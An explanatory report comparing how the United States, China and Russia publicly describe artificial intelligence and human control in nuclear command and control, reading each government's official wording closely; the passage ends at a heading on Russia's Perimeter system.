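# How the United States, China and Russia talk about AI in nuclear command and control

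## What is nuclear command and control, and whose words about AI count as official?

Nuclear command and control (NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. The United States, Russia and China are all modernising their nuclear forces, and all three governments have spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) in military command. All three say they maintain some form of human control over nuclear use. They have said much less about the systems that warn a leader of an attack, lay out the options and pick the targets, and the sources for those statements vary widely in authority.

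The Pentagon assigns NC3 five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). The system must meet two competing demands: it must always carry out a launch that the President has ordered, whatever the conditions, and never allow one that the President has not ordered. Its hardware has been built piecemeal since the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that it now comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

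Russia's system resembles the American one in age and size. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe each as a Cold War network of hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. They write that engineers must now update both systems while keeping them running. They describe China's system as much simpler, with little old hardware to retrofit, so China can deploy new technology faster. Their source for the claims about China dates from 2019, and China has enlarged its arsenal quickly since then.

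### From sensor to launch order

The American chain is the best documented. It starts with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, so every later step has to fit into the time left.

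In 2011, U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear deterrence, issued a 111-page instruction on how its operators should treat sensor reports. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a redacted copy that Hayes's Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, though Hayes argues that its main design still holds. STRATCOM divides warning into three jobs. Detection means distinguishing a launch from background noise, such as an aurora or solar glare, and from known satellites overhead. Discrimination means using the missile's heading and location to work out whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. Operators can adjust how many mistaken reports they tolerate in each job, but according to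 the instruction, the possibility of such reports "can never be eliminated".

Making an alarm more sensitive lowers the chance of missing an attack but produces more false alarms. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, American commanders want the fastest possible report and accept that more of the reports will be false. For an attack on North America, they demand warning that is "unambiguous". No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm of one so far has been false, and a leader who receives the next will have good reason to doubt it.

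During assessment, operators try to determine whether a warning is real. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collates the data, and its users rely on a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two independent sources that work on different physical principles should show the same thing. Infrared satellites and radar are the standard pair. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, then validates the event and warns both governments.

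If the attack looks real, the President joins an emergency conference call with the defence secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other commanders. According to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, these advisers give the President their assessment of the attack and explain the options. STRATCOM prepares those options beforehand, and Harvey, writing for Nautilus, says it can also quickly adapt its plans to unforeseen cases. The President has minutes to choose. One option is launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. Critics cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who can start nuclear war* say that this option, combined with the President's sole authority, carries the greatest risk of miscalculation. Defenders of the current system reply that enough American weapons would survive a first strike, and that nothing obliges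 a President to fire early.

To order a launch, the President opens the "football", a case that a military aide keeps nearby, which holds communications equipment and a codebook. The President then gives identifying codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Washington think tank Brookings (2020) says the Secretary of Defense or another official would generally verify that the order came from the President. That official has no vote on the decision. STRATCOM sends the order as an emergency action message, and the crews in silos, submarines and bombers verify it again and carry it out.

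Software already does some of this work, and AI could do more. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, and secondarily for target planning. Their primer and two earlier studies, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) and *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), together identify seven places where AI could enter the system.

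| Point of entry | What AI could do there | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Separate a missile's signature from noise | A false alarm or a missed attack |
| Data fusion | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data; tell warheads from decoys | One wrong picture in place of two independent ones |
| Decision support | Forecast an adversary's moves; propose or rank options | Leaders choose from a misleading list |
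| Target planning | Find mobile missiles; update and reorder target lists | A strike on the wrong place |
| Communications | Route messages around damaged links | An order arrives late or not at all |
| Cyber defence | Watch the networks for intruders | An intruder goes unnoticed, or real traffic stops |
| Maintenance | Monitor the health of equipment | A radar or missile fails when crews need it |

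Some rows are more dangerous than others. Saltini points out that a fault in choosing a communications path may do little harm, while the same fault in a system that advises on strategy could be grave. Errors can also spread between rows, because the output of one step is the input of the next. A false launch report from a sensor shows up in the commanders' picture of the war and can then reorder the target list. Data fusion is a particular concern because dual phenomenology protects against error only as long as the two sources are independent. If one model processes both streams, a single flaw can make the satellite and radar data appear to agree. Experts from the nuclear powers who took part in Saltini's tabletop exercises saw this problem and asked for separate warning systems that do not share AI data sources.

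### Fixed rules, learned patterns and language models

A government that announces "AI in early warning" may be referring to a decades-old kind of technology. From the late 1950s, the American SAGE air defence network used linked computers to correlate radar tracks of incoming bombers and direct interceptors towards them. McDonnell and colleagues at the research organisation CNA count SAGE as an early case of AI by the standards of its day, because they define AI to include any computer that performs tasks people associate with intelligent beings.

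SAGE is an example of fixed-rule automation, in which programmers write the rules and the machine applies them. An engineer can later trace why the system produced a given result. Such systems work well only when inputs are predictable. During the Cold War, both superpowers used them for warning, missile guidance and launch-order planning, and both learned that they were prone to false alarms.

A machine learning program derives a rule from examples, such as thousands of images with and without a mobile launcher, rather than following one that a programmer wrote. Deep learning does this with many layers of artificial neurons, and the resulting rule is spread across so many adjustable numbers that even its builders struggle to explain a single output. Developers would also have to train a model for nuclear crises largely on invented examples, because there have been very few real ones.

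Large language models are a branch of deep learning, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a sentence. Large enough models can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans, but they can also state falsehoods confidently. Saltini thought this made the models of 2023 largely unfit for critical decision systems, and she called for a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3. The models have improved a great deal since then, but there are still few real nuclear crises for them to learn from.

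Officials seldom say which of the three they mean. Saltini found that the policy community was generally confused about this. Governments also keep secret which algorithms they intend to use.

### Loops, control and trust

"Human in the loop" is the American phrase for a rule that a person must take part in decisions on nuclear use. Its fullest official version is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" at every step "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning and advice that come before it, though "critical" leaves open how early in that process a human must be involved.

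Chinese, Russian and UN texts more often use the term "human control", which is broader and does not by itself specify the step at which a person must act. Two governments could both endorse human control even if one lets software draw up the target list and the other forbids it. Saltini reported in 2023 that all five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty stressed human oversight, but that it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it.

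Both phrases describe a person's place in the process, but not how much that person relies on the machine. Overtrust is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, and psychologists call the resulting pattern of error automation bias. An officer who approves every alert satisfies the requirement for a human in the loop but adds nothing to safety. Speed makes overtrust more likely, as does a machine that holds more information than its supervisor can check. Saltini warned that under such conditions people could become passive observers of the software. People can also trust a machine too little. In Saltini's exercises, some participants, notably younger ones, were inclined to trust the AI, while many others set it aside for older systems in the middle of a crisis. Chinese specialists have written at some length about overtrust among commanders.

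### Ranking the sources

The words of a head of state carry the most authority. The American President alone can order nuclear use, Russia's system also has a single decision-maker, and Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's forces. But leaders tend to speak broadly. Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world and Xi's call for China to march in the "front ranks" of AI theory don't indicate how either country would use AI in nuclear command and control. At a Defence Ministry board meeting in December 2022, Putin demanded that the armed forces use AI at all levels of military decision-making. That demand is more relevant, but it does not mention nuclear weapons.

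Laws and published doctrine come next. Several agencies have usually argued over the wording, and the text stands until someone replaces it, but these documents differ in force. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that launch requires positive human actions. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition. A Nuclear Posture Review binds the administration that wrote it, but later administrations can choose whether to follow it. Russia's nearest equivalent is the Fundamentals of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence, a presidential document last revised in 2024. In China, the State Council's 2017 AI development plan calls for AI to enter defence innovation quickly, but it is a plan for technology and industry and a poor guide to nuclear doctrine.

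Submissions to the United Nations and votes there are useful because they put all three governments on record on the same question. Diplomats speak on instruction from their capitals, so their statements are official. However, these statements are meant for a foreign audience, and voting for a General Assembly resolution creates no legal duty.

Commanders rank below presidents but usually know more about the equipment. In his 2025 statement to Congress, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 and said that human judgement would remain the final authority. It was the first STRATCOM posture statement to include a section on the subject. Valery Gerasimov, Chief of Russia's General Staff, told foreign defence attachés in December 2021 that a stability agreement with Washington should cover AI, among other matters. Both men had an interest in what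 they said, because Cotton's remarks could affect a budget and Gerasimov's could affect a negotiation.

Military textbooks and journals carry less authority than all of these, and individual scholars carry less still. A textbook ranks somewhat above an article because an academy has chosen to teach it to officers. An article in a journal of the PLA (the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) or in Russia's *Voennaya Mysl'* ("Military Thought") is evidence of what officers are debating, but not of what the government has decided. Published views sometimes conflict even within one ministry, so they cannot all be policy. The Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* reports that some researchers in Russia's Defence Ministry expect machines to take over more of the functions people now perform, while others there object that a neural network learns only what its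 experts knew and what the official manuals contain.

A single essay by a Chinese colonel is not enough to establish Chinese policy, and an American example shows why. In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks*, an online defence magazine, that the United States should build an AI-based NC3 system to keep up with shrinking attack times. Within weeks, Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that AI as a decision-maker would be a "recipe for disaster". Later that September Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he wanted AI throughout the department but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. Sensible readers did not take Lowther and McGiffin's article for American policy.

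Officers writing in a controlled press at least argue within limits that their superiors tolerate, so their articles are still useful evidence. A worry that recurs for years among writers from institutes that help to draft doctrine is stronger evidence than any one article. Some sources are harder to classify because they fall between official statements and such articles. In 2021 a group from a research centre of the Russian Defence Ministry wrote that AI should help analyse the situation when leaders weigh the use of strategic nuclear forces, with the final decision left to the responsible officials. This is unusually specific, but it comes from staff researchers, and readers should not give it the weight of a minister's order.

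The United States has the fullest public record because its institutions require disclosure. Congress pays for NC3, calls commanders to testify each year and writes its concerns into law, and its research and audit offices publish their findings. Citizens can also demand documents. Hayes's companion piece, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines another released instruction, in which STRATCOM treats NC3 as a system it can test and gives a figure for the reliability of its procedures. No comparable document from Russia or China is public. McDonnell and colleagues call the United States "far more transparent" about military AI than either rival.

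This imbalance makes American plans look larger, because more of them are visible, and leaves analysts guessing about China and Russia. CNA's researchers, who worked in English, Russian and Mandarin, attached a probability to most of their findings. They could give only a "roughly even chance", or 45 to 55 percent on their scale, that China was pursuing AI for early warning. Having more American material can also mislead analysts. Saltini and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI into American NC3 has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the national laboratories. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads, so their contracts are weak evidence about the systems that carry a President's order.

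### What earlier comparisons covered

The CNA study compared the three countries' programmes more than their statements. It sorted open sources by nuclear function and type of AI in a matrix completed in 2022. Experts at two workshops then considered how the three arsenals might interact around 2035. The study concluded that AI could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on how it is used. The matrix has separate labels for classic AI, machine learning and deep learning but none for large language models, which reached the wider public only as the study was nearing completion.

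Saltini came closer to comparing statements. The European Leadership Network commissioned literature surveys from non-governmental experts on China, France, Russia and Britain, and she added the United States using open documents. Her table separates official sources from expert ones for each function. Every entry in the Russian column, from early warning to communications, relies only on expert sources. The Chinese column has official sources for early warning, command and targeting, but Saltini noted that Beijing had not directly addressed AI in nuclear weapons systems. She wrote this a year before Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The network's survey of *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* likewise attributes the fear of AI-enabled drones to "Russian literature". The State Department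 funded both Saltini's project and CNA's, so much of what outsiders know about the Chinese and Russian debates comes from American-funded research.

The main study of official discourse in the strict sense is Nadibaidze and Miotto's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (2023). They read American documents from 2014 to 2023, taken from the websites of the White House, the Defense Department and other agencies with AI policies. Their Russian documents, from 2017 to 2023, came from the websites of the president, the government and the Defence Ministry, and from keyword searches of the news agencies RIA Novosti, TASS and Interfax. Their approach is constructivist, a school of international relations which holds that states' beliefs about one another help cause their actions. They found that each government had portrayed its rival's AI as a threat, and that the two discourses fed a cycle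 of misperception that the war in Ukraine made harder to break.

The study leaves out China, citing its relatively small stockpile, then about 410 warheads. It covers military AI as a whole, so its result shows mutual suspicion between the United States and Russia but not what either has said about warning or target planning. The two sets of documents also differ in kind. Remarks to a news agency tend to be blunter than policy papers on a ministry's website, which may explain some of the difference in tone between Moscow and Washington.

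*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) refers to divergent ideas of deterrence among the nuclear powers, but its only case study is Russia. It uses Western thinking as a contrast and mentions China only in passing. Its sources are Russian doctrine, leaders' statements and secondary literature. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer in meaning to "restraining" or "holding back", and it implies acting early, whereas the English word implies a threat held in reserve. Russian doctrine also places high value on uncertainty about how, when and where Russia would retaliate. Zatsepina argues from these differences that decision-support software built on one side's assumptions will misinterpret the other side's signals, quickly and opaquely.

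Zatsepina's whole argument depends on the step from doctrine to software, which is also its least supported part. She says that her analysis is conceptual and makes no claim about what Russia has installed. A program that predicts an enemy's intentions almost certainly contains some theory of deterrence, but one that tracks missiles may contain none. She also fails to separate her sources by rank, quoting the Defence Ministry researchers of 2021 directly after Putin and his defence minister as though they spoke with similar authority.

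Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compare Chinese and Russian academic debates on how AI will change warfare in general. Academic debates are among the least authoritative sources, and these are mostly not about nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026) objects more broadly to the literature on AI and strategic stability. He argues that much of it assumes uncertainty about AI will push states towards dangerous capabilities and doctrines. Under other assumptions, the same uncertainty could make states more careful with nuclear weapons.

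## Who decides to launch, according to each government?

All three governments have publicly stated that people decide on nuclear use. The United States did so in 2022, China in a joint statement with President Biden in November 2024, and Russia in early 2026, in a report to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most of these statements are a single sentence long. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects most of the wording and describes "a broad but loose consensus" among the nuclear powers. They agree that a machine should not make the decision, but differ on how much of the process before and after it also needs a person.

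### The United States: "informing" and "executing"

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress had created, recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", wording that covers only the moment of authorisation.

In August 2022 the United States made a wider commitment, jointly with Britain and France, in a working paper for that year's NPT review conference, a periodic meeting where members review the treaty. The three countries promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on nuclear use. Two months later the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review repeated most of that phrase, but replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop" and referred to the President's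 decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use instead of sovereign decisions.

The sentence gives the choice itself to the President. "Informing" covers the warning, assessment and advice that come before that choice, and "executing" covers sending the order and carrying it out. By including "informing", the Biden administration promised that people would help prepare the information on which a President acts, which goes further than preventing a machine from firing missiles on its own.

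The scope of that promise depends on what counts as "critical". A program that merges satellite and radar data into one attack assessment is presumably critical to informing the President. A filter that throws out solar glare before any officer sees it is harder to classify. If it throws out a real launch by mistake, the President never hears of the attack, which is a good reason to call the filter critical. But if that meant a person had to check every flash, no warning system could work.

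The posture review's promise of human control also covers decisions to end nuclear use. Under its wording, a program that cancelled a planned second salvo without human approval would break the promise, just as one that fired it without approval would. The Chinese and Russian statements on human control don't mention ending nuclear use.

The Pentagon already had a definition of "in the loop", which the Arms Control Association traces to 2012. Under that definition, a weapon has a human in the loop if a human operator must select specific targets and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. These terms suit a drone or an air-defence gun but fit nuclear command badly. A President chooses among prepared options whose targets planners picked long before, and a radar that only provides information does not engage targets.

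Saalman (2026) points out in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that Washington uses the term "human control" for nuclear decisions and "human judgement" for the use of conventional force. Some aircraft and missiles can carry either kind of weapon, so it isn't obvious which standard applies to the software aboard them.

Congress wrote a narrower rule than the Biden administration's. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, protects only the principle that carrying out a President's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions", meaning that a person has to do something for the launch to go ahead. This is firmer than the phrase "in the loop" because it would exclude a system that fires unless somebody stops it. But Congress left out "informing" the President's decision. Software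 could detect an attack, judge it real and write the list of options with no person involved, without violating the principle, as long as people carried out the order.

The second Trump administration has not written a nuclear posture review. Every previous administration since 1994 had used one to set out its position on using nuclear weapons (Mennesson and Harjani, *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2025). On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he did not expect to conduct a formal review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term (what the government said publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons) "was very good". Two days later he told a House committee, "We're actually thinking about a nuclear strategy". Both remarks appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture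 Review* (2026).

Colby's answer left it unclear whether the pledge on AI still stood. The first Trump administration published its review in 2018, and the Arms Control Association's list of American commitments to human control starts in 2022. If the 2018 review was again the operative text, current doctrine no longer included the promise of a human in the loop, and no one had announced the change. The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan did not restore the promise. Mennesson and Harjani found that it does not deal with nuclear command at all. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* had to piece together the administration's nuclear policy from strategy documents and officials' speeches, and it found the January 2026 National Defense Strategy "relatively light on details" about nuclear posture. The United States nonetheless cited that strategy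 and the National Security Strategy to the 2026 NPT review conference as its most recently published nuclear policies.

It also gave the conference a new national report, which the Arms Control Association dates to May 2026 and which included the pledge again. The Trump administration promised to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" presidential decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. The Arms Control Association reads this as a reaffirmation of the existing policy, probably correctly, but the wording changed. Biden's officials had required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. Trump's officials dropped that phrase and added "in all cases".

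Trump's wording drops "critical", so nobody can exempt a step by calling it minor. It also drops "all actions", which may allow some steps to run without a person. If a warning passed through five automated steps before one officer saw the result, an inspector applying Biden's wording would ask about each critical step and might find several with no person involved. Under Trump's wording, the inspector would ask whether a human took part in informing the President in this case, and that officer might be enough. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence. The report also carries less weight at home than a posture review, because it explains American policy to other governments and gives no instructions to STRATCOM.

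In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on AI in the military domain. China and Russia replied, but the United States appears not to have. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises the replies. The UN library's catalogue entry for that report lists 31 states as contributors, including Britain, France, China and Russia but not the United States.

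### China: "relevant weapon systems"

China's official texts on AI rarely touch on nuclear weapons. Saalman found one brief nuclear reference in the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, about security at nuclear power plants. In a 2021 position paper on regulating military AI, China called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", but it submitted the paper to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that does not deal with nuclear arms. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked governments to be prudent and responsible in military AI. A Chinese leader first affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, in the joint statement with Biden.

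China returned to its older wording five months later. In its reply to resolution 79/239, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), it urged states to "always regard human as the final subject of responsibility" and to keep relevant weapon systems under human control. The reply does not contain the word "nuclear".

Much of the text is advice to other countries. It says that they, "especially those major countries", should refrain from using AI to seek "absolute military advantage". China also proposed that governments test AI systems according to their level of risk and manage them in tiers. Nuclear command would surely belong in the top tier, but China did not say so or describe how it would apply the idea to its own forces.

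China's arms control white paper of November 2025 is the most authoritative Chinese text on the subject, because the State Council issued it and it covers nuclear policy as well as AI. In it, China wrote that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

It is unclear which systems count as "relevant", but the natural reading is weapons that use AI. The phrase might then exclude a nuclear missile with no AI on board, and also an early warning network that relies heavily on AI, because a radar is not a weapon. The AI that worries specialists in nuclear command is mostly in warning and decision support, which China's phrase covers poorly. The stated purpose is also narrow. It covers a weapon that fires without orders, which is an unauthorised action, but not a launch that a leader orders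 because a program has misread the evidence, since that launch is authorised.

The language of responsibility has a similar limit. A person can be responsible for a decision without having much influence on it, as a minister is for a department's mistakes. If "ultimate responsibility" means only that somebody answers for the result afterwards, a commander who accepts a machine's advice without reading it still meets the requirement.

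Saalman sees the white paper as a step back from the 2024 statement, to a "broader formulation" that leaves out nuclear weapons. She concludes that China's posture is open to "ambiguity and change". The sequence of texts also supports a milder reading, because China used the phrase "relevant weapon systems" both in 2021, before the statement with Biden, and in April 2025, after it. The phrase appears to be China's standard language for military AI in general, and the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons an exception made with an American president. China has not withdrawn that sentence, but it passed up a good opportunity to repeat it as national policy in a white paper about arms control.

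China does repeat its no-first-use pledge. In its July 2019 defence white paper, it committed itself to never using nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" and said it kept its forces at the minimum level that national security requires (excerpted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs*, 2026). According to Saalman, China restated the pledge in both its May 2025 white paper on national security and the November arms control paper.

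An American president may consider using nuclear weapons in a range of extreme circumstances, including in response to some non-nuclear attacks. Under China's no-first-use policy, its leaders may consider it only after another state has used nuclear weapons, so they must first establish that this has happened. If they wait until warheads have exploded on Chinese soil, this will be obvious, and an AI program that saves a few minutes adds little. In that case, no-first-use is a safeguard against launching too quickly because of AI, and Beijing has some reason to think it needs to say less about AI than Washington does.

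China's no-first-use pledge is a weaker safeguard if China intends to respond before the warheads land. Its leaders would then rely on sensors and software to determine whether the condition for nuclear use had been met, and a false alarm could lead them to strike first while believing they were retaliating. China's November 2025 white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities the country is building, a few lines from its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Both capabilities can fit a policy of retaliation, but they make accurate warning more important, and the pledge does not cover how Chinese leaders would check a warning.

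China also says less than the other two about who decides. The United States and Russia each name their president, but China names no person or body in its reply to the UN or in the white paper's sentence on AI. Saalman's account of the command structure relies on a 2024 study by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American military research centre. These outside analysts place nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission and think its orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint campaign commands. This would be faster, and it would leave fewer officers between the commission and the missile to question an order. The published statements on AI do not make clear whether Xi could order a launch alone, as an American president can, or would need the commission's agreement.

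By late April 2026, just before the NPT review conference, China had also not given the treaty's members a fuller version. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the states' submissions, noted at the time that China had sent neither a national report nor figures for its arsenal.

### Russia: "an important constraint"

Russia reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president. In its national report for the 2026 conference, it cited its Military Doctrine and its policy on nuclear deterrence as the basis for this rule. Russia adopted the current version of that policy by presidential decree on 19 November 2024 (Russian Federation, 2024).

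Russian officials had spoken of AI and nuclear deterrence together before then, but with a different concern. Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era* quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, who is responsible for arms control, as saying that recent groundwork in nuclear deterrence would ensure Russia's security "for decades to come". He was speaking on 25 June 2024 at the Primakov Readings, a foreign policy forum in Moscow (TASS, *Available nuclear deterrents to ensure Russia's security for decades to come*, for the forum and day; Anadolu Agency, *Russia asserts it has resources to signal nuclear deterrence to the West*, 2024, for the year).

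Ryabkov's remark is weaker evidence about AI than the headline suggests. A questioner at the forum asked whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of competition over AI, and he said it could. In the TASS account, he credits the point to Putin and does not mention AI. He gave much the same assurance at a later Valdai Club debate, where, according to TASS, he cited Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He is claiming that Russian weapons will still get through whatever AI does for the other side's defences, which has no bearing on who or what would order their use.

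Russia explained its view of human control over weapons with AI at some length in its reply to resolution 79/239, calling such control "an important constraint". It never mentioned nuclear weapons in the reply, so applying the reply to nuclear command goes beyond what Russia wrote. The Arms Control Association dates the reply to December 2024, but that is the date of the resolution. Russia must have sent the reply between then and 5 June 2025, when the Secretary-General published his report.

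The Russian definition of control is loose. Russia wrote that a weapon's control system should allow for intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which could change how the weapon behaves or switch it off. The "or" matters, because an upper-level control system might itself be a machine. Russia added that states should choose their own forms of human control and could ensure it "by means other than direct control". It then listed eight such means:

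- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults
- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, where and on what scale the system operates
- intervening in time and switching it off
- testing it in real operating conditions
- allowing only trained people to operate it
- controlling the production of the parts and the whole
- controlling their disposal

Of the forms of human control on Russia's list, only timely intervention clearly requires a person to act while the weapon is operating. Most of the others take place during manufacturing, testing or planning. Under this list, a state could claim human control over a weapon because its engineers had tested it well. Russia's separate list of ways to reduce risk includes continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission in an emergency, which Americans would call having a person "on the loop".

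Among its measures for reducing risk, Russia recommended giving priority to AI in gathering and processing the information needed for military decisions. This would matter a great deal if Russia applied it to nuclear command. American officials treat "informing" decisions as a step that needs human involvement, whereas Russia presents it as a comparatively safe use of AI.

Russia also argued that AI could reduce the harm from an operator's errors and from "his mental or physical state, moral, religious, ethical attitudes". The argument concerned protecting civilians, since a tired or prejudiced soldier may fire at the wrong people. In a nuclear launch, however, a person's moral reluctance is one of the main reasons to have a person involved.

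Russia objects to further rules because it holds that existing international law applies in full, that states have not agreed on what counts as a weapon with AI, and that talk of "responsible" use serves Western governments, which would then judge everyone else. It asked states not to put existing highly automated systems into a special category that needs immediate bans. It also rejected terms including "meaningful human control" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as having no general relation to law.

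The Russian Federation (2026) took the same position in a working paper for UN consultations that June. It called talks on restrictions "premature" until states share a basic vocabulary, and asked who would decide whether a country's use of AI was responsible, and by what criteria.

Russia's question is fair, because "meaningful human control" has no settled legal definition and a government could abuse a vague standard to condemn a rival. But Russia's own phrase, "an important constraint", is at least as vague, and its papers are inconsistent about the terms they reject. In a June 2026 paper, Russia called "reliability" too subjective to bring into the discussion, yet it also named greater reliability as the first method of maintaining human control and listed it among AI's advantages. Russia accepts human control but refuses to define the standard and keeps the choice of method for itself,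 so outsiders would struggle to test that control.

Russia's language on nuclear weapons is stronger. Its national report for the 2026 conference said that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the country's top military and political leaders. The report added that technological progress would not alter this approach, which "remains an absolute constant". *Messages from Moscow* called the statement encouraging and reported no earlier statement like it from Russia.

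Russia's "decisive" is the most demanding adjective in the three countries' statements because it requires that the person's part settle the outcome. The American and Chinese texts require a person to be present, in control or responsible. Russia's phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" also covers more than a decision to launch and could include warning and planning, but Russia did not specify any step at which a person must act.

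The translations also leave some doubt. *Messages from Moscow* has "strict control", while the Arms Control Association's machine translation has "strict oversight". The original is probably *kontrol'*, a Russian word that often means checking on something rather than steering it, so the phrase may describe a leadership that checks on its nuclear forces without directing every step.

The national report is hard to reconcile with the two papers on military AI. Russia may have meant the nuclear promise as a stricter rule for nuclear weapons alone. The word "decisive" and the reference to top leaders support this reading. Alternatively, Russian officials may believe that good design and testing can supply human involvement in nuclear command, just as they believe it can supply human control elsewhere. The June 2026 paper, which came after the national report, neither repeats the nuclear promise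 nor exempts nuclear weapons from its flexible definition of human control.

### A human who only confirms

Suppose a program merges satellite and radar data and reports an attack with high confidence. An officer has two minutes to review the report, cannot see how the program reached its conclusion, and presses "confirm". The leader then receives three options ranked by the software and picks the first. People take part at two points, and the leader gives the order. The table shows how each government's wording applies to this case and to two simpler ones. The answers are based on a literal reading of that wording, and a government could interpret its own wording differently.

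| Statement | Could a machine order a launch? | Could a warning reach the leader with no human check? | Could a person simply confirm the machine's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | No | No, if the check is a "critical" action | Yes |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | No, as a statement of policy | Yes | Yes |
| US national report, 2026 | No | Unclear; one person elsewhere in the process might be enough | Yes |
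| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | No, if nuclear forces are "relevant" | Yes, unless a warning system is a weapon | Yes |
| Russian national report, 2026 | No | Unclear; "the field of nuclear weapons" may include warning | Doubtful, because the human part must be "decisive" |

The governments have been clearest about a machine that launches on its own, which is the least likely case. Few people in any of the three capitals argue openly for one. A more realistic worry is that an officer will simply confirm what a machine recommends. Mennesson and Harjani argue that under the pressure of a crisis, operators may defer to recommendations that "superficially appear more precise and neutral" than their own judgement. They also stress that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries have been exploring AI elsewhere in the command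 system.

Only Russia's word "decisive" seems to rule out a person merely confirming the program's conclusion, but outsiders cannot observe how much a person's judgement shaped a secret decision. They could assess only a more specific commitment, such as a promise that an officer will always see the raw sensor data as well as the program's conclusion, or that one of the two independent warning sources will not use AI. A government could also set a minimum time for review, or publish how often its officers overrule the software in exercises. The statements include no such commitment, and the Arms Control Association finds no agreed guidelines on how states might use AI tools in nuclear operations.

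Mennesson and Harjani ask whether American and Chinese AI policies are silent on nuclear command because of inattention or deliberate ambiguity. Either is plausible. A government that described exactly where people check its warning data would also tell an enemy where to aim a deception. But a government can keep the details secret and still say that the checks exist, as the United States did in general terms when it wrote "informing".

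The statements also do not specify who must act if the leader cannot. The United States and Russia name a president, while China's texts on AI do not identify anyone. If an attack destroyed the capital, an automatic system might give a surviving duty officer the power to launch. A human would still be in the loop, but not one that any of these governments has mentioned. Soviet engineers built Perimeter to prepare for the loss of the leadership.

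## What is Russia's Perimeter system, and how do Russian officials speak of it?

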